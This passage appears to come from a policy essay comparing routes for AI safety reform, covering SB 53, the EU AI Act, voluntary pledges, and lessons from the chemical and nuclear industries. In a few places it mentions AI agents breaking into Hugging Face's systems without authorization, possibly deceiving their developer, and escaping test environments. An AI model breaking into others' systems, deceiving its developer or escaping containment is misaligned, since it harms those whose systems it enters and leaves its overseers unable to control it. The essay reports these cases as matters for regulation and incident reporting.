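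It's too early to judge these powers by fines, since an investigation can easily last longer than four months. The Commission does not have to announce requests for information, so news coverage is also a poor guide to how often it has used the powers. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the EU market before August 2025 into compliance, so the Commission cannot yet enforce the rules against some older models.

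### What a fine costs a large developer

SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, according to O'Melveny. For a developer with annual revenue of $50 billion, that is less than 11 minutes of sales. An EU fine of 3 percent of annual turnover would cost the same company $1.5 billion, or about 11 days of sales. To collect that much under SB 53, California would have to prove 1,500 violations and win the maximum penalty for each.

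California's fines could accumulate if a company's breach lasted for months or affected several models, but the company could probably still pay them easily. Its executives have more reason to worry about an investigation. A subpoena can reveal embarrassing facts, and a court order can change how the company tests every future model. Customers and investors may also react to a finding that the company broke the law, even if the fine is trivial.

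A developer could also lose access to the EU market. If the same company made a fifth of its sales there and had to withdraw its models for 30 days, it would lose about $820 million in revenue, a little over half the fine.

### What the laws caused

Twelve companies had safety frameworks by May 2025, before SB 53 passed, so the existence of those frameworks in 2026 is not evidence that the law worked.

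OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, released on the day the Illinois House passed SB 315, is better evidence. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* describes it as "expressly designed to align" with the three states' requirements. The framework covers cyberattacks, dangerous weapons, loss of control and harmful manipulation, according to Tech Jacks Solutions. These are the four risks that the EU's code of practice requires companies to cover. OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework's list of risks in 2025, so the code is the most likely reason the new document covers manipulation.

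OpenAI published this separate compliance document more than three months after the Midas Project accused it of breaking its existing framework. Having two documents may make the promises in the older one harder to enforce, though there is no evidence that OpenAI wrote the new one for this reason.

Adding a risk to a document doesn't mean anyone will test for it properly. Tech Jacks points out that nobody independently audits OpenAI's framework and that the company decides how to measure its own performance. SB 53 doesn't solve this problem, because it sets no specific standards for companies' disclosures, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. A company could comply by describing its old practices under new headings.

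Actions with a date, such as a new test, a new risk officer or a delayed release, help distinguish real change from compliance on paper. The 2026 pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic qualify, but they are weak evidence that the laws caused change because most of them followed incidents.

SB 53 also hasn't stopped companies from weakening their promises. In February 2026, less than two months after the law took effect, Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause. According to KQED, the Future of Life Institute's latest safety index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned commitments to pause. The law makes companies publish and justify material changes to their legally required frameworks, but it doesn't forbid the changes.

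Some of the law's effects may not be visible. Before 2026, companies did not have to send California their assessments of models in internal use. An executive who knows that officials will read a summary may take the assessment more seriously. But the reporting duty applies to assessments the company has chosen to make, and Arnold and Llerena warn that without minimum requirements, such a duty gives a company a reason to assess less.

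### Closing the gaps

*Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment study by Ziosi and 12 co-authors, calls SB 53 a critical first step. It recommends that California prioritize strengthening the network of people and organizations able to evaluate models and companies' claims, making sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and preparing for AI systems that could fully automate AI research and so speed up their own development.

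The study also identifies choices officials must make when implementing the law, including which companies to cover, how detailed frameworks should be and how to prioritize incidents. Michael Chen, who co-wrote the study, now works at the emergency office, which must make the last of these choices. A reformer could therefore offer that office a method for sorting incident reports without waiting for an amendment.

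Arnold and Llerena would require developers to report incidents that are unexpected, reveal advanced abilities in areas such as biology or cyberattacks, or expose a security failure. The requirement would cover models that the public can't use, since developers often run their most capable models internally first, sometimes with fewer safeguards. To keep reporting manageable, a company dealing with an emergency could send a brief notice first and the details later. Regulators would need the power to ask follow-up questions, such as when the company detected the problem and whether it had seen similar ones before. They would also need permission to share the answers with federal officials, because some state laws restrict such sharing.

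OpenAI asked California in August to strengthen SB 53. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) describes this as a change of position on a law the company had opposed, although the California bill it fought in 2024 was SB 1047. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, OpenAI wants developers to monitor models in training or testing for behavior that could both get around another organization's security and expose its confidential information. It also wants stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development.

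The proposal would fill part of the gap, but monitoring a model is different from telling the state what it did. The definition is also narrow, because the behavior must do both. An agent that took over a public website without seeing any confidential information might fall outside it. A drafter could add a simpler reporting duty, such as this illustration:

A frontier developer must report to the Office of Emergency Services any event in which its frontier model gained access to another person's computer system without authorization, whether or not the event caused injury. The report is due within 15 days of the developer discovering the event. The duty covers models in training, testing, internal use and public use.

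Under this wording, OpenAI would have had to report the attack on Hugging Face without anyone first deciding whether the agents had deceived OpenAI or how much they had increased the risk of a catastrophe.

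## Choosing a route and an order

A reformer who wants developers to report their models' break-ins can ask California to amend SB 53, or ask one company to start reporting next week. The company could agree or change its mind quickly. An amendment would bind every developer the law covers, but legislators might take two years to pass it, or might reject it. The reformer also has to judge whether a company's early agreement would make the amendment easier or harder to pass.

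### The routes compared

| | One company's policy | Joint pledge | State law | EU AI Act and code | Federal law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to effect | Weeks to months | Months | 11 months in Illinois, 23 in California | 10 months to write the code; fines possible a year later | None has passed |
| Developers covered | One | Those that sign | All above the threshold | All above the threshold; the code covers signatories | All above the threshold |
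| Strength of the text | Whatever executives accept | Whatever the most reluctant signatory accepts | Mostly disclosure; audits in Illinois | Outside evaluation and a decision on acceptable risk | Strong in the July 2026 bill |
| Compliance | Hard for outsiders to see | Hard for outsiders to see | An attorney general can sue | The Commission can demand documents and impose fines | Federal and some state officials could sue |
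| Durability | Until the company changes it | Until signatories lose interest | Until legislators or Congress change it | Until the EU amends the Act | Until Congress changes it |
| Ease of correction | Days | All signatories must agree | A new bill, or an agency rule in New York | Guidance or a revised code | A new bill or an agency rule |

The state figures measure the time from the introduction of the first frontier bill to the date the resulting law takes effect. Illinois was quicker partly because it could copy California.

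Reformers easily overlook the last row. When models become too capable for a test to be useful, as happened with Anthropic's quick biology tests, a company can replace the test in days. If a statute names the test, developers have to keep running it until legislators change the law. It is therefore safer to put the duty to test in a statute and the names of the tests in a company framework or a code.

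### Which reforms suit which route

Company executives are the right people to approach about a reform that nobody has tried. When Anthropic and OpenAI let in embedded evaluators, they were still working out with the evaluators who could interview whom and what the evaluators could publish, so a legislature would have had to guess at those terms.

Directors are better placed to make a reform that takes a decision away from executives, such as requiring a committee to approve large training runs, because they can adopt it without waiting for a law.

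Some reforms need powers that only a public authority has. A company can't exempt an audit report from public records law, force a rival to report incidents or fine itself. These reforms should go to a legislature from the start.

A law also suits reforms that could cost a careful company sales, such as delaying a model until its security is good enough, because it binds rivals too and avoids the antitrust risk of an agreement between them. But American legislators have repeatedly removed limits on release from their bills. The remaining options are the EU code's rule on acceptable risk or a body such as OpenAI's safety committee, which can already halt a release.

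Technical details, such as how long an evaluation should last, fit best in a code or an agency rule. Publication duties can take either route, since most large developers already publish frameworks and a law mainly affects the rest.

### How companies can forestall a law

Critics of voluntary commitments often suspect that companies make them to avoid regulation. In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (1998, published in the *Journal of Law and Economics* in 2000), Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett worked out when this strategy would succeed and who would benefit. They quote an appliance industry official who thought the only way to avoid regulation was "to move faster than the government".

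The model concerns pollution and has three stages. Companies first decide how much pollution to cut voluntarily. Consumers see what the companies have done and decide whether to campaign for a law. A campaign has a fixed cost, for learning about the problem and getting organized, plus the cost of lobbying against the companies. If consumers campaign, the lobbying on both sides determines how much further the companies must cut. The companies then make and sell their products.

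Campaigning is expensive, so consumers will settle for less than a law would give them. In a hypothetical case where a law is worth 100 to consumers and winning it costs them 30, they would end up with 70.

Now suppose the companies have already acted voluntarily. A law would add to what they had done and bring the total to, say, 104. Consumers would have less left to gain, so they would lobby less, and the campaign would cost only 28. They would end up with 76. To keep consumers from campaigning, the companies must therefore offer voluntary measures worth at least 76. In general, they choose the smallest voluntary cut V for which

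U(V) = U(T(V)) − m(V) − f

Here U is the value to a consumer, T(V) is the total cut if consumers campaign anyway, m(V) is what each consumer spends on lobbying, and f is each consumer's share of the organizing cost. In the example, 76 = 104 − 28.

Companies make this offer only if it is more profitable than fighting the campaign. When organizing is so expensive that consumers would never campaign, companies do nothing. When organizing is very cheap, the offer may have to be so generous that companies prefer to fight. Between these extremes, companies do less voluntarily as organizing becomes more expensive. They can forestall a law in more situations if they coordinate, because otherwise each is tempted to leave the effort to the others. Maxwell and colleagues therefore argue that antitrust law should let companies agree on voluntary pollution cuts.

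### When the public gains or loses

In the example, consumers end up with 76 instead of 70, even though the companies cut pollution less than a law would have required. Both sides save the cost of a political fight. Maxwell and colleagues prove that whenever companies forestall a law in this model, consumers are better off than if they had fought for one from scratch. The proof assumes that lobbying by one side doesn't greatly change how effective the other side's lobbying is.

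The comparison is between voluntary action and the campaign consumers could actually have run, rather than the best possible law. Campaigns tend to produce too little regulation because each of millions of consumers can leave the work to someone else. Voluntary action may produce even less.

AI pledges often don't meet the model's condition that a voluntary step be binding, as it is when a company builds cleaner equipment into its factory. In the model, a step the company can reverse has no strategic effect because consumers wouldn't be fooled by it, but real campaigners might be. If they disband after a pledge and the company drops it two years later, they lose the protection and have to organize again.

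Consumers in the model can also see how much companies have done. AI campaigners may not be able to, and one who mistakes safeguards worth 40 for safeguards worth 76 will stop too early. Finally, the model's companies are identical, so none of them is a careless holdout that would act only if a law required it.

In another model, by de Bettignies and Robinson, companies sometimes lobby for poor rules and then profit from behaving better than those rules require, which can leave the public worse off. Reformers should therefore check what a company lobbies for as well as what it promises.

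Maxwell and colleagues tested one prediction of their model, that companies do more voluntarily when regulation is more likely. They looked at state-level releases of 17 then-unregulated toxic chemicals from 1987 to 1992, when total releases fell by 40 percent. They used membership in two environmental groups to measure the threat of regulation, and adjusted statistically for the possibility that pollution affects membership.

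One extra member per thousand residents was associated with releases per unit of industrial output about 5 percent below the average. This fits the theory, but well-organized residents might also embarrass a polluter into cutting releases even with no prospect of a law.

A disclosure law probably helped. From 1987, companies had to report their toxic releases, and the public could see the figures from 1989. Companies whose share prices fell most when the figures first came out later cut their releases more than others in their industries. A modest disclosure law can thus increase voluntary effort by making it easier to find out who is doing badly. SB 53 does this less well because it gives the public descriptions instead of comparable numbers and keeps incident reports confidential.

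### The case for voluntary practice first

Wildeford argues that voluntary practice often prepares the way for law. Rules for a new technology are hard to write in advance, and trying one out shows whether it is workable. Early airlines adopted safety practices and technical standards through their associations, and these later became the basis of federal aviation rules.

The American frontier AI laws partly fit this pattern, since legislators borrowed the topics of the companies' frameworks but few of the commitments. Wildeford also doubts that there is enough time to follow the pattern with AI. Airlines had decades to develop their standards. Pennsylvania passed its first dam safety law after a collapse in 1911 killed 78 people, but lawmakers can't learn from an AI accident if society doesn't survive it.

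The two theories are compatible. A pledge provides wording and evidence for a later bill if people are still working on the bill, but it delays the law if legislators or campaigners treat it as a substitute. Even a sincere pledge takes up legislators' and campaigners' time. The Center for AI Safety's *Voluntary Commitments are Insufficient* argued in 2024 that company scaling policies were useful but did not deserve most of the AI safety movement's political energy.

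One reader replied that companies lose interest in making concessions if reformers dismiss each one as soon as they have won it. Large organizations also find it easier to create teams and procedures than to remove them, so a voluntary practice may last longer than its legal status suggests. A reformer can act on both points by crediting a company for its pledge, publishing the practice's costs and findings, and continuing to work on the bill.

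### The chemical industry's Responsible Care program

The main American chemical trade association created Responsible Care in October 1989, after accidents such as the one in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people. Public opinion had turned sharply against the industry. According to Nash, trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that citizens and governments see as unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking self-control.

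Every member of the association had to adopt the program, which contained more than 100 management practices. Members graded their own progress, and no outsider had to verify it. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the program but had never done so. A board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Cunningham (1994), in *Policing Pollution*, had already warned that the program gave companies a reason to let others do the work.

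In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox tested whether the program worked, using data from 1987 to 1996 on 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies. They estimated each plant's expected emissions from its size and line of business and compared these with its actual emissions, giving more weight to more toxic chemicals. About 130 of the companies were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996.

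Companies with high emissions for their line of business were more likely to join. In the main analysis, members then improved more slowly than non-members. The difference was not statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for each company's fixed characteristics, although that test depends mostly on the few companies that joined or left during the period. The study is good evidence that the program did not speed up members' improvement, but weaker evidence that it slowed them down. It covers only toxic emissions, so it can't rule out benefits such as fewer accidents.

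The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the same decade, and the decline was at least as fast among companies outside Responsible Care as among its members. Someone who looked only at the members could easily have credited the program for the decline. Judging an AI pledge likewise requires comparing the companies that signed it with those that didn't.

By 2002 the program had added a mandatory security program with outside verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). King and Lenox's research played a direct role in improving the program, according to a federal report cited in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*. In the same article, King says effective programs share several features, including a threat from outside, impartial checks and a way to revise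 the rules.

### The nuclear operators' institute

The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in March 1979 led utilities to create the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). A panel set up by President Jimmy Carter had recommended creating it, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). Rees's detailed 1994 history, *Hostages of Each Other*, credits this kind of self-regulation with transforming the industry's safety standards, operations and management.

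INPO inspects its members instead of relying on the grades they give themselves. It was inspecting 104 reactors at 66 sites every 24 months when a federal commission studied it after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation*. The chair of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, calls these inspections "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does".

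The industry had unusual reasons to cooperate. It had only 26 operators, and another bad accident anywhere could have ruined them all. As Reddy explains, federal law also made every operator share the costs of a major accident beyond what private insurance covered, so each had a financial interest in the others' safety. Regulation limited competition between utilities, so they could more easily share what they learned.

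Nuclear utilities couldn't run a reactor without the government's permission. As of 2000, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the industry's self-regulatory body, had twice shown its findings on a plant to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which carried out its own inspections and in one case ordered a shutdown. King and Lenox suggest that this threat of enforcement may explain why INPO succeeded where the chemical industry's Responsible Care program had not.

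The evidence for INPO's effect is less rigorous than the chemical study's. Every American utility with a nuclear plant belongs to INPO, so researchers can't compare members with non-members, and federal oversight continued alongside it. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that MIT researchers who modeled INPO's effects in 1998 found fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. Those are useful signs of good operation, but major accidents are too rare for their absence to show whether INPO reduced the risk. Project on Government Oversight's *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996) disputed the NRC's claim that oversight had improved, pointing to high-priority safety issues that had stayed open for nearly 20 years.

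INPO is now having trouble getting newcomers to join. Only one of the nine companies in a federal pilot program for advanced reactors has joined its program for reactor suppliers. Camacho also reports that the NRC's chair has justified plans for fewer government inspections by citing the industry's strong safety culture. This is a warning for AI reformers, because even a successful voluntary system can give officials a reason to reduce their own checks.

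### How frontier AI differs

| | Responsible Care in the 1990s | Nuclear institute | White House AI accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | About 180 | 26 operators | Six |
| Who checks | Each company | The institute's inspectors | An auditor the company chooses |
| Cost of doing badly | Embarrassment | Pressure from peers; the regulator can close the plant | Embarrassment |
| Competition | Direct | Limited | Direct |
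| Measure of performance | Toxic emissions | Shutdowns and other plant data | None agreed |

Like nuclear power, frontier AI has few companies, and a disaster at one could hurt them all. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) draws on nuclear power and aviation to argue that groups of developers can use their expertise to reduce risks. It also makes recommendations to national regulators, so it doesn't treat industry groups as a complete substitute for government.

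But American developers don't need a license, so if a member of an AI institute refused to cooperate, no regulator could routinely stop that member from operating. Developers also compete directly, and a detailed account of how one company controls its models could help a rival. Their shared reputation is a weaker incentive too. After the attack on Hugging Face, California sued only OpenAI, and Anthropic was able to sell shares to the public the same month.

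The nuclear model is harder to copy for AI because a developer can release several models in the 24 months between INPO inspections. AI also lacks a measure, like the count of unplanned reactor shutdowns, that would let outsiders notice a decline in safety.

Offshore oil is a similar case. *Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter of the oil spill commission's report, says that the industry will not reduce risks enough without effective government oversight, and that oversight alone can't reduce them as far as possible. According to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety*, the commission wanted industry involved because no government body could match private companies' operational knowledge. On this evidence, an AI pledge is most likely to work if inspectors check compliance and a regulator can act on what they find.

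### A worked example

Suppose a reformer can seek a joint pledge, a law or both. The values below are illustrative assumptions. Coverage is the share of frontier developers that the reform would reach, and strength is how the final text compares with the original proposal.

| | Pledge | Law |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of adoption | 0.6 | 0.15 |
| Coverage | 0.4 | 1 |
| Compliance | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Strength | 0.8 | 0.6 |
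| Start | Now | After two full years |
| Duration | 2 years | 5 years |
| Expected value | 0.27 | 0.41 |

The expected value is the product of the chance of adoption, coverage, compliance, strength and duration in years. For the pledge, 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 2 = 0.27. For the law, 0.15 × 1 × 0.9 × 0.6 × 5 = 0.41. A value of 1 would mean one year in which every developer fully carried out the original proposal. Although the law will probably not pass, its expected value is equivalent to about five months of full implementation, compared with about three for the pledge.

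If only the first five years count, the law is in effect for just three of them. Its value falls to 0.24, which is lower than the pledge's. Someone who expects the greatest danger very soon should therefore care more about speed than someone planning for the next decade.

Now suppose that a successful pledge cuts the chance of a law passing from 0.15 to 0.05, because legislators think the problem is solved. If the reformer seeks both, the overall chance of a law is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.09. The law contributes 0.09 × 0.9 × 0.6 × 5 = 0.24. Adding the pledge's 0.27 gives a total of 0.51.

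| What counts | Pledge alone | Law alone | Both at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| First five years only | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.41 |
| All years, with a five-year law | 0.27 | 0.41 | 0.51 |
| All years, with a ten-year law | 0.27 | 0.81 | 0.75 |

Seeking both a law and a voluntary pledge is better than seeking only the law if the law would last five years, but not if it would last ten. The two options break even at a little over eight years. A pledge can forestall the law, and the harm from that grows with the time the law would have lasted, so it can eventually exceed the pledge's benefits.

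The result depends heavily on how the pledge affects the law's chance. If voluntary practice raised that chance to 0.25 by showing that the reform works, seeking both would be worth 0.84 even with a five-year law. No study of AI policy shows whether a pledge does more to help or hurt a law's chance, so a reformer should run the calculation under both assumptions.

The reformer could also seek the law first and ask for the pledge only if the bill fails. If the chance of a pledge stayed at 0.6, this order would be worth 0.41 + 0.85 × 0.27 = 0.63 with a five-year law, which is better than seeking both at once. But companies may lose interest in a pledge once the threat of a law has gone, as the model by Maxwell and colleagues would suggest. If the chance of a pledge after a failed bill fell below about 0.28, seeking both at once would be better.

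The calculation treats all developers as equally dangerous. If the companies that refuse to sign are the careless ones, coverage of 0.4 overstates the pledge's benefit.

### A decision procedure

1. Mark any part of the proposal that only a government can provide, such as fines or a duty on unwilling companies. If the proposal is useless without it, start with a legislature or regulator.
2. Ask what would happen if a single company adopted the reform. If it would produce useful evidence or protection, approach that company now. If the company would mainly lose customers, seek a rule for every developer.
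3. Compare the date by which the reform is needed with the earliest date a law could take effect. If the law would be too late, seek a voluntary measure to cover the gap.
4. Run the calculation with a low and a high estimate of the law's chance. If the preferred route changes, find out more about the legislature before committing.
5. Ask the bill's sponsor and main supporters whether they would keep working after a pledge. If they would not, wait until after the vote to seek one.
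6. Write terms into the pledge that help a later law.
7. Set a review date and decide in advance what would justify switching routes.

For the sixth step, a reformer could propose wording such as this illustration:

> This commitment begins on March 1, 2027 and ends on March 1, 2029. Every six months, the Company will publish the costs and results of carrying it out. The Company supports a law that would place the same duty on every frontier developer, and will not cite this commitment as a reason to oppose such a law.

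The end date gives reformers a reason to return, and the published results give legislators evidence. A company that refuses the last sentence may hope the pledge will replace a law.

### Signs that a route is failing

Good figures can hide a failing reform if they measure the wrong thing. The oil company BP reported in 2009 that its injury rates and spills had fallen by about 75 percent since 1999. But an explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 people during that decade, and the Deepwater Horizon disaster killed 11 in 2010. Investigators of the refinery explosion found that BP had measured and rewarded preventing individual injuries but not controlling major hazards. Similarly, an AI developer could complete every promised test on time while its agents kept escaping from the test environment.

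| Route | Warning sign | What to try next |
|---|---|---|
| Company policy | The first deadline passes, or the company loosens a definition just before a release | The directors, or a large customer's contract |
| Board or trust | Management proposes a threshold that no planned model would reach | An attorney general or a legislator |
| Joint pledge | Signatories do no better than other companies, or the least careful developer stays out | A bill that uses the pledge's wording |
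| State law | Amendments replace a duty to act with a duty to describe, or add protection from lawsuits | A narrower bill, or another state |
| EU code | Most signatories rely on the same exception | Guidance from the AI Office |
| Federal law | The duties shrink but the limits on state law remain | Opposition to the bill, and a return to the states |
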